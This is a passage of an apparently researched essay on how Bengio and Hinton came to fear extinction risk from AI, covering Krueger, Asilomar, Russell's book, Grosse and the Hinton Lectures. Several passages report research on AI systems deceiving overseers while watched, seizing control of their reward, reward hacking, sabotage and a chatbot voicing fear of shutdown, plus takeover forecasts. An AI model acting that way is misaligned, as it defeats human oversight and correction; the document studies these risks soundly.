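Krueger did his doctorate at Mila with Bengio's colleague Aaron Courville. In 2018 he interned with DeepMind's safety team. In 2020, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, he and Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI, released ARCHES, a long paper on research directions for reducing existential risk. He then became a professor at Cambridge.

The public mood changed sharply in the spring of 2023. In *Facing AI extinction*, an April article for New Scientist, Krueger (2023) described the White House press secretary laughing at a question about whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone, and asked why so many researchers played the danger down. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics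 and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, and Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Krueger told both the Commons committee and Mattila that he had initiated the statement. News coverage at the time gave more attention to the organisation that published it. The New York Times, for example, interviewed the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, for *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. Krueger's claim rests mainly on his own word, but he has made it repeatedly, including to a parliamentary committee, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it.

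Bengio and Hinton had both changed their minds before they saw the statement on human extinction, which Krueger, a former student of Bengio's, had started. Bengio had signed the call for a pause in March, and Hinton had announced his departure from Google at the start of May. Bengio's signature is therefore weak evidence that Krueger had gradually persuaded him. Krueger did help to find a wording that both men and several hundred others could agree on, and unlike the 2015 text, it mentioned extinction.

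Later in 2023 he joined the founding team of the UK government's AI Safety Institute, and left early in 2024 after about six months. He told Mattila that he couldn't continue his public outreach there, and that the institute's technical research and safety tests seemed inadequate to the risk. He returned to Mila that year as a professor, and in 2025 founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns to end the race to build superintelligence. His view of the danger has hardened. He told the committee that superintelligent AI was about five years away if nobody intervened, and that stopping it should be every country's top foreign policy priority. In September 2026 he warned that even slowing AI development would not be enough (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*).

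His reasons have changed much less. In 2015 he told Bengio's lab that competition would push companies and governments to use powerful AI despite the risks. In 2026 he told Mattila that businesses where people still make the decisions will lose to those that leave decisions to AI, until people no longer control much.

### The people Bengio thanked

Bengio thanked Krueger and fourteen other people at the end of his August 2023 essay on how AI researchers confront catastrophic risks. Krueger was at Cambridge by then, so the two had stayed in touch or got back in touch. Bengio didn't say what each person had contributed. Some may have argued with him about AI risk, and others may only have corrected a draft.

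At least two others had worked on AI safety before. Sören Mindermann had written a 2018 paper with Stuart Armstrong, the Oxford researcher who also co-wrote the MIRI paper on shutting systems down. It showed why a machine can't work out what people want just by watching them. The same behaviour could come from a person pursuing one goal well or another goal badly, and a preference for simple explanations doesn't settle which. This is a problem for Russell's proposal that machines learn human values by observation. The collaboration also connected Mindermann to Bostrom's institute several years before he worked with Bengio.

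Niki Howe, a doctoral student at Mila, wrote a paper with Krueger and two others in 2022 on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. They defined the problem mathematically and found that it is very hard to rule out. By their definition, a simplified score is safe only if raising it can never lower the true score, and few simplified scores meet that condition when the system's behaviour is unrestricted. Howe may have become interested in safety through Krueger, or may have sought him out because of an existing interest. The joint paper doesn't show which, or whether either Howe or Mindermann first came to the subject through a fellowship or a training programme.

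Most of the others on the list have no such obvious connection. Valérie Pisano, who is listed first, was running Mila at the time. The list probably records who was around Bengio when he wrote the essay. He had already changed his mind by then, so the list can't establish who changed it.

Working at Mila did not make people worry about extinction. Bengio said in 2023 that the most common reaction he got there came from people mostly concerned about current harms, such as discrimination. In July of that year, three Mila-affiliated researchers, Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie, published an article with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google Research arguing against prioritizing existential risk. *Disagreements over the prioritization of existential risk from AI* (2023) mentions the article. The three Mila researchers knew Bengio and the technology at least as well as most students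 did.

### How much a student can know

Bengio has confirmed the most important part of Krueger's story. When Lovely asked him how the field used to see existential risk, he mentioned Krueger as a master's student who was "very concerned about these questions". Bengio said he had first encountered the idea a decade earlier, which dates it to 2013, the year Krueger arrived. Krueger was therefore probably one of the first people to make the argument to Bengio in person, and possibly the first.

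They differ a little on how Bengio responded. Bengio told Lovely that he "didn't really pay too much attention". That seems inconsistent with eleven emails and a radio appearance. Perhaps he enjoyed the argument in 2015, believed he had won, and stopped thinking about it. Krueger felt he was on his own, so he had much more reason to remember it.

As Bengio's student, Krueger could reliably report what Bengio said in meetings and emails, but it was much harder for him to know what Bengio believed. Bengio could have called safety research worthwhile because he was becoming convinced of it, because he thought students should be free to choose their own topics, or because he wanted to be kind to Krueger. Krueger's interpretation has also changed with his hopes. In 2016 he called the new attitude in machine learning "tremendous progress". Ten years later he summed up Bengio's position in the same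 period as "You're probably kind of wasting your time".

Krueger has some motive to exaggerate his influence, since he now leads a campaign and benefits from being known for having been right early. But his memoir is mostly about failing to convince people. He says he argued about the risk at every opportunity for a decade, and he doesn't claim to have converted his supervisor. The anonymous commenter of 2017 comes closest to claiming that, but he said only that he had made Bengio more interested.

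Bengio says it took ChatGPT's performance to alarm him, after he had read a book by Russell. Arguments from a trusted student were presumably not enough, since he wasn't alarmed until 2023. Krueger's years of arguing might still have mattered, because a frightening idea is easier to take seriously when a sensible person you know has long believed it. Bengio hasn't said whether that was true for him, and Krueger isn't in a position to know.

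## What did Stuart Russell and the safety conferences change for Bengio?

Bengio first came across the idea of existential risk from AI in about 2013, and he argued about it with Krueger well before he spent much time with the people Krueger had been reading. He met many of them in January 2017 at the Future of Life Institute's conference in Asilomar, California. In 2019 he read and publicly recommended a book by Stuart Russell, one of the speakers there, but he didn't become alarmed until early 2023.

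### The guests at Asilomar

Bengio almost certainly missed the institute's earlier conference, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme and identifies the people in the group photograph. It names Russell, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Sutskever, but not Bengio or Hinton. Some attendees may be missing from the photograph, but Bengio also said in 2017 that he had not really known this community before. He seems to have signed the institute's 2015 letter without having met most of the people behind it.

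More people attended the Asilomar conference. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists a scientific committee of an economist, the physicist Max Tegmark and five computer scientists, including Russell, Peter Norvig and Bart Selman. Nobody on the committee came from Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's institutes. The sponsors included Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, so some of the money came from the safety community.

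The guests came from every part of that community. Yudkowsky, his colleague Nate Soares, Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, and Scott Siskind, who blogs as Scott Alexander, came from rationalist circles. Bostrom, Ord, MacAskill and Stuart Armstrong came from Oxford. Yudkowsky, Soares and Armstrong had co-written the paper that Krueger quoted to Bengio's lab in 2015. Many machine-learning researchers also came, including Sutskever, Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Richard Sutton. Some guests, such as Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, were openly sceptical of the fears about superintelligence. Hinton is not on the guest list.

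Bengio spoke twice. On Friday morning he gave the second talk of the opening session, which reviewed progress since Puerto Rico, and Russell spoke later in the same session. On Saturday morning Bengio joined a panel on whether and when human-level AI would arrive and what obstacles remained. Bostrom, Musk and Russell spoke on that afternoon's panel about what would happen if it did arrive, but Bengio was not on it. The organisers apparently wanted him as an expert on the technology.

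Yudkowsky appeared on the Thursday, on a panel about what could go wrong with very capable AI. The panel was part of a workshop for the institute's grant recipients, held just before the main conference. Bengio was not on the workshop's programme and may not have arrived yet. The two men could easily have talked over a meal, but nothing in the programme or Bengio's later comments suggests that Yudkowsky made an impression on him.

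### What Bengio told the organisers

Bengio enjoyed the conference. When Conn (2017) asked him for the highlights in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, he first mentioned the economists, especially Jeffrey Sachs's data on automation, and then safe AI. The safe AI discussions had left "a strong impression" on him because they included interesting technical work and were not only about fear. As an example he named only Russell, whose proposals he found well thought out and "pretty inspiring".

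This was a change from the attitude in Bengio's lab two years earlier. By Krueger's account, people there had dismissed Russell as a relic of AI before machine learning. Conn then suggested that Bengio had thought less about safety before the conference. "True," Bengio replied, adding that it was "not a community I really knew before".

That is slightly surprising from someone who had sent eleven emails on the subject. Most likely he meant the people he met at Asilomar, since until then he had known their arguments mainly through a student and the newspapers. He may also have thought of the 2015 debate as an argument about the distant future, and only at Asilomar seen a research field he could take part in.

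Bengio told Conn that the conference had also been useful for a grant he was working on, probably the one Open Philanthropy announced later that year. If so, he was already willing to do safety research when he arrived at Asilomar, and the LessWrong commenter who credited the conference with changing his mind had the order slightly wrong.

At Asilomar, Bengio worried most about people misusing AI, which he thought the participants had discussed too little. In his view, most of them, including Russell, concentrated on AI that does something its makers didn't intend, and he wanted them to pay as much attention to people who use AI unethically. He sounded much more alarmed by a talk on military AI, apparently given by Heather Roff of Oxford, than by superintelligence. He hadn't realised that armed forces were already playing with words to hide how they used AI in weapons, and he said people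 needed "a wake up call".

### The principles he signed

The Asilomar conference produced a list of 23 principles, which Bengio signed. The organisers had drafted the list from existing reports and revised it after surveying the guests. At the conference, small groups suggested changes, and then everyone voted on each version. The final list kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

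Unlike the 2015 letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) mentioned existential risk. Under Principle 21, planning for catastrophic or existential risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact", so someone who thought the expected impact was tiny could sign without committing to do anything. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed even though he thought talk of imminent superhuman AI distracted people from larger problems such as job losses. Bengio's signature is therefore weak evidence of how likely he thought extinction was.

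His comments on individual principles are more useful. He felt strongly about sharing the wealth that AI creates, because he expected more misuse in an unequal and violent society. He also thought "assured" was too strong in the principle on value alignment, which calls for designs whose goals "can be assured to align with human values". He said many human values are innate, so a machine might not be able to learn them from data, and people might not be able to spell them out through philosophy or introspection. He would have preferred "we'll do our best".

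This doesn't quite fit his later memory of his views. In 2023 he told Lovely that he might once, perhaps as recently as five years before, have said that people would just build smarter machines to do what they wanted. But in January 2017 he already doubted that anybody could guarantee this. He could have admitted that without much worry if he expected superhuman machines to be fifty years away. He probably thought that imperfect alignment would be good enough, or that there would be plenty of time to improve it.

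Asilomar didn't leave him worried about extinction. He was still calling such fears science fiction when Ford interviewed him in 2018.

### *Human Compatible*

Russell's *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, presents at length his argument about machines with the wrong objective. Bengio read and evaluated a preprint. In his August 2023 essay, he says he understood the argument "intellectually" but had not digested what it meant for him and his career.

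Some evidence from 2019 suggests that Bengio took Russell's book *Human Compatible* seriously. *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019), a collection of advance praise from Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, includes a few lines by Bengio. He described machines that "do what we ask but not what we really intend" as a fundamental challenge for humanity, and called the book essential reading for anyone who cared about the future. That September, in a public argument on Facebook, he asked LeCun to respond to Russell's point that a machine pursuing a goal would have a reason to stop people switching it off.

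Bengio's praise for Russell's book is weak evidence that it changed his mind, because people write generous things on book jackets. Judea Pearl, another Turing Award winner, wrote that the book had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns". Bengio recommended it without saying anything like that, and his later account explains why. He still thought AI research was on a good path, apart from problems that regulation could fix, such as discrimination and autonomous weapons.

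Bengio says the arguments that kept him calm are still common among AI researchers. He expected human-level AI to be decades to centuries away, with the benefits coming first. The systems in his lab were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also thought human-level AI would probably work quite differently from those systems, so nobody could design safety measures for it yet.

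All of these arguments depend on when human-level AI arrives. If it is close, the benefits may not come much before the danger, and the dangerous systems may well resemble the ones already in the lab. Russell's book was about how hard machines would be to control, and Bengio could accept most of it without giving up his reasons for calm. He said he was glad that other people studied safety, and he went back to his main project, giving neural networks deliberate, step-by-step reasoning.

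### The winter of 2023

When ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and those he found reassured him that it was still far from being able to reason. Within a month or two, he grew increasingly impressed. The best systems had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected, and they could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4 followed in March and was clearly better at reasoning.

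His own research made this more frightening. For more than two years he had been working on a way of training large networks that he hoped would supply the missing kind of reasoning. Ordinary methods had already produced ChatGPT, and he thought he might know how to close part of the remaining gap. He could no longer defend an estimate of decades to centuries, so he changed it to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

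He then signed the March 2023 letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, which had also run Asilomar, organised the letter, so he was dealing with people he had known for six years. But most of the worries he describes from this period are close to his old ones. He thought bad actors could cheaply retrain or prompt a harmless-looking model to attack democracy or national security. He also saw how easily people could turn a chatbot into a program that pursues goals on the internet, which brought him closer to Russell's problem.

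Bengio describes the letter before he says that he "started reading more about AI safety". He concluded from this reading that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable, while researchers, himself included, were racing to build one. The essay doesn't necessarily follow the order of events, and he may have begun some of the reading before he signed. Still, by his account, he was already alarmed, and the safety literature made him more so and shifted his concern from what people might do with AI towards what AI might do by itself.

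He also credits Hinton. In a talk at Cambridge in May 2023, Hinton explained why a machine that worked on the same principles as human intelligence would automatically end up superhuman, because computers can pass knowledge to each other many orders of magnitude faster than people can by talking. Bengio puts the rate for speech at 39 bits per second. Hinton gave the talk after Bengio had signed the pause letter, so it can't have started the change in Bengio's views, but it means their warnings were no longer fully independent by the summer of 2023.

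### How he has told the story since

Bengio has told this story many times. ChatGPT is always the main event, but the roles he gives Russell and his own family have varied.

Bengio gave Russell the most credit in the autumn of 2023, when he told Lovely that after reading *Human Compatible* "it started to dawn on me that, well, the problem is not so easy". When his estimate of the timing changed, he said, it was like adding one and one: nobody knew how to make AI safe, and it might come in five years. In the essay he had stressed how little the book changed. These accounts are compatible, because someone can know an argument for years without acting on it. But the account he gave Lovely makes the book half of the reason for his alarm, and a reader of the essay alone might give it less weight.

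Within months of being persuaded by Russell's book, Bengio had found a simpler reason to worry, which he also described to Lovely. A few people want AI systems to have their own interests and be independent of humanity, so someone might build a dangerous system on purpose. For that scenario, he said, "you don't even need all the complicated arguments" about alignment.

One retelling is hard to reconcile with the others. An April 2024 profile in University Affairs quotes Bengio as saying that "only a few nuts like me were saying we needed to be careful", in a discussion of the 1990s and of malicious use. But he had written in his essay that for most of his career he did not think about how others could misuse his research, and that he had been wrong to ignore it. The quote may refer to his warnings about advertising and weapons in the 2010s. If it refers to anything earlier, the essay is more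 believable, since it is longer, written by him and less flattering.

Bengio's grandson, Clarence, has become more central to his account of recognising the danger of AI. In August 2023, Bengio mentioned the boy, then 20 months old, near the end of the account, as a reason he couldn't brush the danger aside once he had seen it. In a 2025 TED talk, transcribed by The Singju Post, Bengio describes playing with ChatGPT in January 2023, while Clarence played with his old toys, and realising that AI was moving faster than he had anticipated.

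The scene could easily have happened, and it makes a better story on stage than a change in a probability estimate. It also fits Bengio's 2023 remark that he had understood Russell's argument without feeling it. He had no grandson in 2019, and by his new estimate, human-level AI would probably arrive before the boy turned 22. That very likely made a difference, but it probably explains how strongly he reacted better than it explains why his estimate changed.

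In 2026 Bengio talked more about how he had felt and what he was doing about it. Pomeroy and Whiting (2026) begin their write-up of his January interview at Davos with his experiments with ChatGPT in early 2023. He told Fortune (2026) that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" because he had no idea how to fix the problem, and that his work at LawZero had since made him much more optimistic. In April he told Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that deciding to act had saved him from the anxiety. By then he was promoting his own technical solution, and a story that runs from despair to a plan helps to promote it. This is a reason to rely more on the account from 2023, when he had no solution to offer.

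### Exposure and persuasion

Bengio began hearing the argument from Krueger in about 2013. He met the safety community in 2017, read its most respectable book in 2019 and changed his mind in 2023. His statements from 2017, 2018 and 2019 fit this order, so the chronology doesn't depend on his memory. He therefore knew the argument years before he saw ChatGPT, but it would be misleading to credit the safety community with persuading him, because it had about ten years to do so and did not.

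ChatGPT alone can't explain the change either, because other experts saw it and weren't alarmed. LeCun, for example, has said he doesn't think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks. He had also been at Asilomar, so meeting the safety community and then seeing ChatGPT was not enough to persuade everyone. At least one difference was that Bengio had already accepted that control was a hard problem, and he says Russell's book helped convince him.

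Bengio might have become alarmed without Russell's book. Once he expected human-level AI within 20 years, he had good reason to look into the control problem, and he would soon have found Russell's argument. In that case, Russell made him change his mind sooner, and perhaps more confidently. I think the evidence supports no stronger claim than that.

### Writing with Russell and with Toronto

Bengio and Russell were writing papers together by the autumn of 2023. *Science* published two of them the following spring, and both had authors from Toronto.

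*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the stricter proposal. It dealt with AI systems that learn to maximise a reward and can plan much further ahead than people. The humans in charge of such a system can withhold its reward, so a system that plans well enough would have a strong incentive to take that control away from them if it got the chance, and to deceive them until then. Tests are unlikely to reveal this, because a capable system has a reason to behave well while people are watching, and giving it a real chance to take control would be too dangerous. Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should forbid developers from building sufficiently capable systems of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

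The other paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), had 25 authors, who tried to state what they could all agree on. It first circulated in October 2023. They wrote that AI might outperform people across many critical fields within the current decade or the next, and that humanity could irreversibly lose control of it. They saw "no fundamental reason for AI progress to slow or halt at human-level abilities". They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted rules that would tighten automatically when systems reached certain levels of ability.

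When the first version appeared, TIME reported that its recommendations were not new and that the authors were endorsing the consensus of AI policy researchers who worried about extreme risks. The safety community's influence is plain here, since many of its members had been working on such policies for years. Bengio and Hinton mostly added their authority.

The author lists, sorted by where people worked at the time, show who had come together:

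| Workplace | *Regulating advanced artificial agents* | *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal | Bengio | Bengio, Sören Mindermann (also at Oxford) |
| Toronto | Gillian Hadfield, Noam Kolt | Hinton, Hadfield, Tegan Maharaj, Sheila McIlraith |
| Berkeley | Michael Cohen, Russell | Russell, Pieter Abbeel, Trevor Darrell, Anca Dragan, Dawn Song |
| Oxford, Cambridge or RAND | none | Krueger, Ashwin Acharya, Atılım Güneş Baydin, Jan Brauner, Philip Torr |
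| Elsewhere | none | nine others |

Krueger, who had once argued alone in Bengio's lab, was now his co-author, and so was Mindermann. At least four of the 25 authors had spoken at Asilomar: Bengio, Russell, Dragan and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Neither list includes anyone then working at Yudkowsky's institute or Bostrom's. Bengio's co-authors were mostly professors and their younger colleagues, including several who had worried about AI risk long before he did.

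Co-authorship shows that people agreed by the time they wrote, and Bengio had changed his mind before either paper appeared. The author lists are more informative about Toronto. On the paper with Cohen, Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, listed affiliations with the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and Russell's centre at Berkeley. Hinton therefore had a colleague at his own university who also belonged to Russell's group, though we can't tell from a shared affiliation whether he and Hadfield ever discussed extinction.

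## Who in Toronto spoke to Hinton about the risk?

Hinton has credited a Toronto colleague, Roger Grosse, with encouraging him to speak publicly about the danger. Grosse is a computer scientist at the university and a founding member of the Vector Institute. On 31 May 2024, Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, asked Hinton about the moment he left Google. In the transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Hinton said he became "acutely aware" of the existential threat at the beginning of 2023. Around March he started talking to other people who were scared of it, "like Roger Gross, for example, and they encouraged me to go public." He then decided to leave Google so that he could speak freely.

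Software produced the transcript, which explains the missing "e". Toronto Life had already reported in December 2023 that Grosse urged Hinton to speak up, so Hinton almost certainly meant him. The magazine had interviewed Hinton at length and may have heard this from him, in which case both reports depend on his memory. Hinton said "people", but he didn't tell Thompson who the others were.

### What alarmed him

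Hinton says he was already frightened when he had these conversations. At Google he had been trying to work out how analog hardware could run a large language model on 30 watts instead of megawatts. Analog hardware computes with physical quantities such as voltages, which can save a lot of energy. But no two devices behave exactly alike, so one device can't simply copy what another has learned. Hinton had assumed for 50 years that AI would get better as it became more like the brain. He told Toronto Life that his brain-like version used less power but was also less capable, and that it passed on its knowledge about as slowly as a human teacher does. He concluded that digital intelligence was a better form of intelligence, because identical copies of a model can share what each of them learns.

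Chatbots also impressed Hinton. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, reports that he grew more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT. When someone at Fox News asked him for an interview, he wrote back "Fox News is an oxy moron" and then asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It said he was calling Fox News fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that he was calling the channel addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished. But Fox News may well have written to him after he went public, when he was getting many interview requests, so this exchange may not have helped change his mind.

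By the autumn of 2023, Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people in perhaps 5 to 20 years, the same range Bengio had given in August. He had doubted since at least 2015 that people could control something more intelligent than themselves, so he could have become alarmed without anyone in Toronto giving him a new argument.

Hinton's explanation was much the same from the first week. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he told a conference two days after The New York Times published his interview that he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He gave the same reason on The New Yorker's podcast *The Political Scene*, where he called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks". He was acknowledging that other people had worried first, but he didn't say who they were.

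### What made him speak

Hinton usually kept his disagreements with Google private. In 2018, when more than 4,000 colleagues signed an open letter against the company's work for the US military, he didn't sign. He spoke to Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, and came away satisfied that Google would drop the work, according to The Irish Times' *Why 'godfather' of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023). He was willing to criticise the National Security Agency or autonomous weapons in interviews, but people who knew him well told the newspaper that he never aired grievances about his employer, as a matter of principle.

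This loyalty later lost him some goodwill. Google researchers had lost their jobs after writing a paper on AI's harm to marginalised communities, and Hinton had not spoken up for them. According to *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023), some of his former colleagues were outraged when he then left Google with a warning about extinction.

Hinton was apparently still keeping quiet in March 2023. Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause that month, but Hinton did not. Without some encouragement, he might have retired and raised his worries privately, as he had in 2018.

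Aaron Brindle, who had handled Hinton's press relations at Google for years, gently warned him that siding with people who predicted the end of the world could overshadow everything else he had achieved. Hinton told Toronto Life that he didn't care about his legacy: "The best thing you can do with a good reputation is squander it".

Leaving Google and going public were partly separate decisions. Hinton told Thompson that he was 75 and had decided he should retire then anyway. On the day the news broke, he tweeted that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had acted very responsibly (Daily Times, *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*). Grosse and the others therefore probably had little effect on his decision to leave and more on his decision to speak publicly.

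It's hard to say how much the encouragement influenced Hinton's decision to speak. He had other reasons to speak that spring, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March and the pause letter brought the subject into the newspapers. But he mentioned the encouragement himself when asked why he left Google, and he had no obvious reason to make it up.

Hinton rarely mentions Grosse when he tells this story. He may have done so in 2024 because Thompson asked about the moment of departure. Most interviewers asked what he feared, which he could answer without naming anyone. He told Lazarus in 2023 that he talked regularly to Sutskever, who was "quite concerned", but he didn't say that Sutskever had persuaded him of anything. Elon Musk phoned after the announcement to agree that machines would soon take control. Musk thought they would keep people around out of curiosity, which Hinton considered "a pretty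 thin thread for existence to hang on".

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the most recent version, which Hinton gave in Toronto in November 2026. He told the audience that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. This fits his reaction to *The Terminator* in the 1980s. He told Rothman that he hadn't minded that its murderous computer was a neural network, and was pleased that the film made the technology look promising. But his recollections of his earlier views are somewhat simpler than what he said at the time. In 2015 he told Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people, which doesn't fit so well with the assumption he described in Toronto.

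### How Grosse came to worry

Grosse told University of Toronto Magazine in about 2024 that he had been "following the discussions of AI risk for a long time." He had "sort of bought into the arguments" that very powerful AI would probably end badly for people, but thought such AI was far away. As late as 2019, he would have said that deep learning could do many amazing things but couldn't reason. Large language models changed his mind about that, and he moved his research towards safety.

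Grosse didn't say whose discussions he had followed, but his entry in the Future of Life Institute's directory of researchers, *Roger Grosse*, offers a clue. He wrote that people had built dangerous technologies before, but none that deliberately pursued long-term goals at odds with humanity's. He expected machines smarter than people within "the next few decades" and thought the only hope was to prepare well in advance. He was still an assistant professor at the time, and his relaxed timetable suggests he wrote this before ChatGPT.

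The entry also lists research Grosse was planning. In one project, a network would have to prove its answers to a second network that checks them, which should teach it to give answers that people can check too. In another, he wanted to find out when "mesa-optimizers" are likely to arise. These are trained networks that have themselves learned to search for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one their designers intended. The term comes from the safety community, so Grosse had evidently read some of its technical work as well as the general arguments.

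University of Toronto's *What Now?* reports that Grosse joined Anthropic's alignment team during a sabbatical, and he was working there by December 2023. It is unclear whether he had started by March, when he talked to Hinton. In 2024 he won a fellowship, described in Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse*, to work on the evidence that developers would need to show that a very capable system is safe. He wants to measure what each stage of training changes in a model, and to find the chance of rare behaviour, such as carrying out a malicious plan, or an upper limit on that chance.

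Microsoft's Bing chatbot once told a journalist that it wanted to be human and was afraid of being shut down. Grosse didn't believe that it was conscious or afraid, but he wanted to know which parts of its training data had led to that answer. He works on influence functions, a technique for estimating this. He wasn't very worried if the chatbot was imitating science fiction, but he would be much more concerned if some part of the training had rewarded it for preserving itself.

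Hinton would have found this kind of worry easy to take seriously. Grosse studied neural networks at the same university and could explain the risk without imagining a machine that turns the world into paperclips. Some of his ideas still came from the safety community, so they had a fairly short path to Hinton. But the influence Hinton remembers is Grosse encouraging him to go public. They had been colleagues for years and may have discussed the risk earlier, but Hinton hasn't said so.

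### Duvenaud and other colleagues

David Duvenaud, another Toronto computer scientist, began to specialise in AI safety in about 2021. He told Toronto Life two years later that he had feared this would hurt his students' job prospects, because the leading companies wanted fast programmers. He also worried that his own career would suffer if he came across as "some sort of end-of-the-world street-corner guy". Krueger had described the same fear among researchers at Mila in earlier years, and in Toronto it evidently lasted until just before ChatGPT.

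Duvenaud was pleased when thousands of AI researchers signed open letters in early 2023, but he noticed that people kept dismissing them as "a bunch of weird nerds". Hinton was much harder to dismiss that way. Jeff Clune, a professor at the University of British Columbia who also advises DeepMind, called Hinton's warning a "thunderclap". If other worried researchers saw things as Duvenaud did, that would help explain why some of them wanted Hinton to speak.

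Like Krueger, Duvenaud thinks competition will push companies and countries to hand over more and more decisions to machines, until people no longer provide much that anyone needs. The takeover he expects doesn't require the machines to be hostile. Duvenaud didn't tell the magazine where he first encountered the case for existential risk, and there is no good evidence that he discussed it with Hinton before May 2023.

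Other Toronto professors had closer links to well-known people in AI safety, but none is known to have played a part in Hinton's decision. Gillian Hadfield was affiliated with Russell's centre at Berkeley, and from 2018 to 2023 she was also a senior policy adviser to OpenAI. Sheila McIlraith explains alignment with one of Russell's examples, a robot sent to fetch coffee. Both co-wrote the October 2023 paper about managing extreme risks with Hinton, who had by then been warning the public for months.

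Many people close to Hinton disagreed with him about the risk. Nick Frosst was his first employee at Google Brain's Toronto office and later co-founded the AI company Cohere. He told Toronto Life that he and Hinton agreed on most things, but that Hinton overestimated how fast AI would progress. Frosst thinks that language models only predict the next word and "don't have the potential to go rogue", and that talk of extinction makes it hard to discuss jobs or disinformation. Hinton therefore chose whose advice to take, and by March 2023 he had his own reason to seek out people who were scared.

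### The Hinton Lectures

After Hinton went public, the safety community quickly made use of his name. Brownell recounts that in late May 2023, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute emailed Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, to ask him to sign the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The subject line was "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Brena had signed the pause letter, but he was uneasy about this statement and decided not to sign it.

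Since 2024 Hinton has also hosted an annual series of public lectures in Toronto on AI safety. The organisers' records show three series so far, although press reports called the 2026 series both the first and the second.

| Dates | Lecturer | Organisers and sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| 28–29 October 2024 | Jacob Steinhardt, University of California, Berkeley | Global Risk Institute, AI Safety Foundation |
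| 10–12 November 2025 | Owain Evans, Truthful AI | Global Risk Institute, AI Safety Foundation, Manulife |
| 9–11 November 2026 | Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center | Global Risk Institute, AI Safety Foundation, Manulife, TELUS |

Hinton co-founded the AI Safety Foundation, a Canadian charity that teaches the public about AI. In 2024 he, Grosse and Duvenaud sat on its board and on the committee that nominates speakers for the Hinton Lectures, according to *AI Risks and Rewards in the Hinton Lecture Spotlight* (Rickwood, 2024). By 2026 the committee consisted of Hinton, Grosse, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Beth Barnes, whose organisation METR tests what AI systems can do, according to *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (AI Safety Foundation, 2026).

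The named sponsors are ordinary Canadian institutions. Manulife is an insurer, TELUS is a telecoms company, and the Global Risk Institute works on risk management for financial firms. Hinton's wider advocacy has received money from funders closer to the safety community, including US$700,000 from the foundation Good Ventures in January 2026.

All three lecturers had worked on AI safety for years before Hinton began to warn about it. Steinhardt had discussed Bengio's views on LessWrong in 2016. According to Krueger, Evans had gone into AI because of the risk before Krueger did. Christiano has written about alignment for more than a decade. He also developed the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers while at OpenAI, so he would have been a natural choice even if the committee had not been interested in extinction risk.

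Some lecturers were gloomier than others. Steinhardt put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10%, and the chance that it brings immense economic value and radical prosperity at 50%. He called himself a "worried optimist", while Hinton was a "worried pessimist". Global Risk Institute's *AI RISING* (2024) summarises his two talks, which also covered phishing, addictive virtual companions and the concentration of the AI market in a few companies. The next year, Evans talked about how advanced systems can deceive people and even sabotage their work, according to Global Risk Institute's *The Hinton Lectures* (2025).

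Christiano was far more alarmed in 2026. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would be in charge and nobody could stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he thought the odds were "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit two months earlier, while warning that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

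The lectures began more than a year after Hinton changed his mind, so they can't explain why he did. But because of them, he now spends time with safety researchers and helps choose which ones speak to the public in Toronto, and some of their views may well have influenced his since. His view on the central point has hardly changed. In November 2026 he told the audience that there are "not many examples in nature" of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones, which is almost exactly what he had said at the Royal Society in 2015.

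## What did Ilya Sutskever carry between Toronto and OpenAI?

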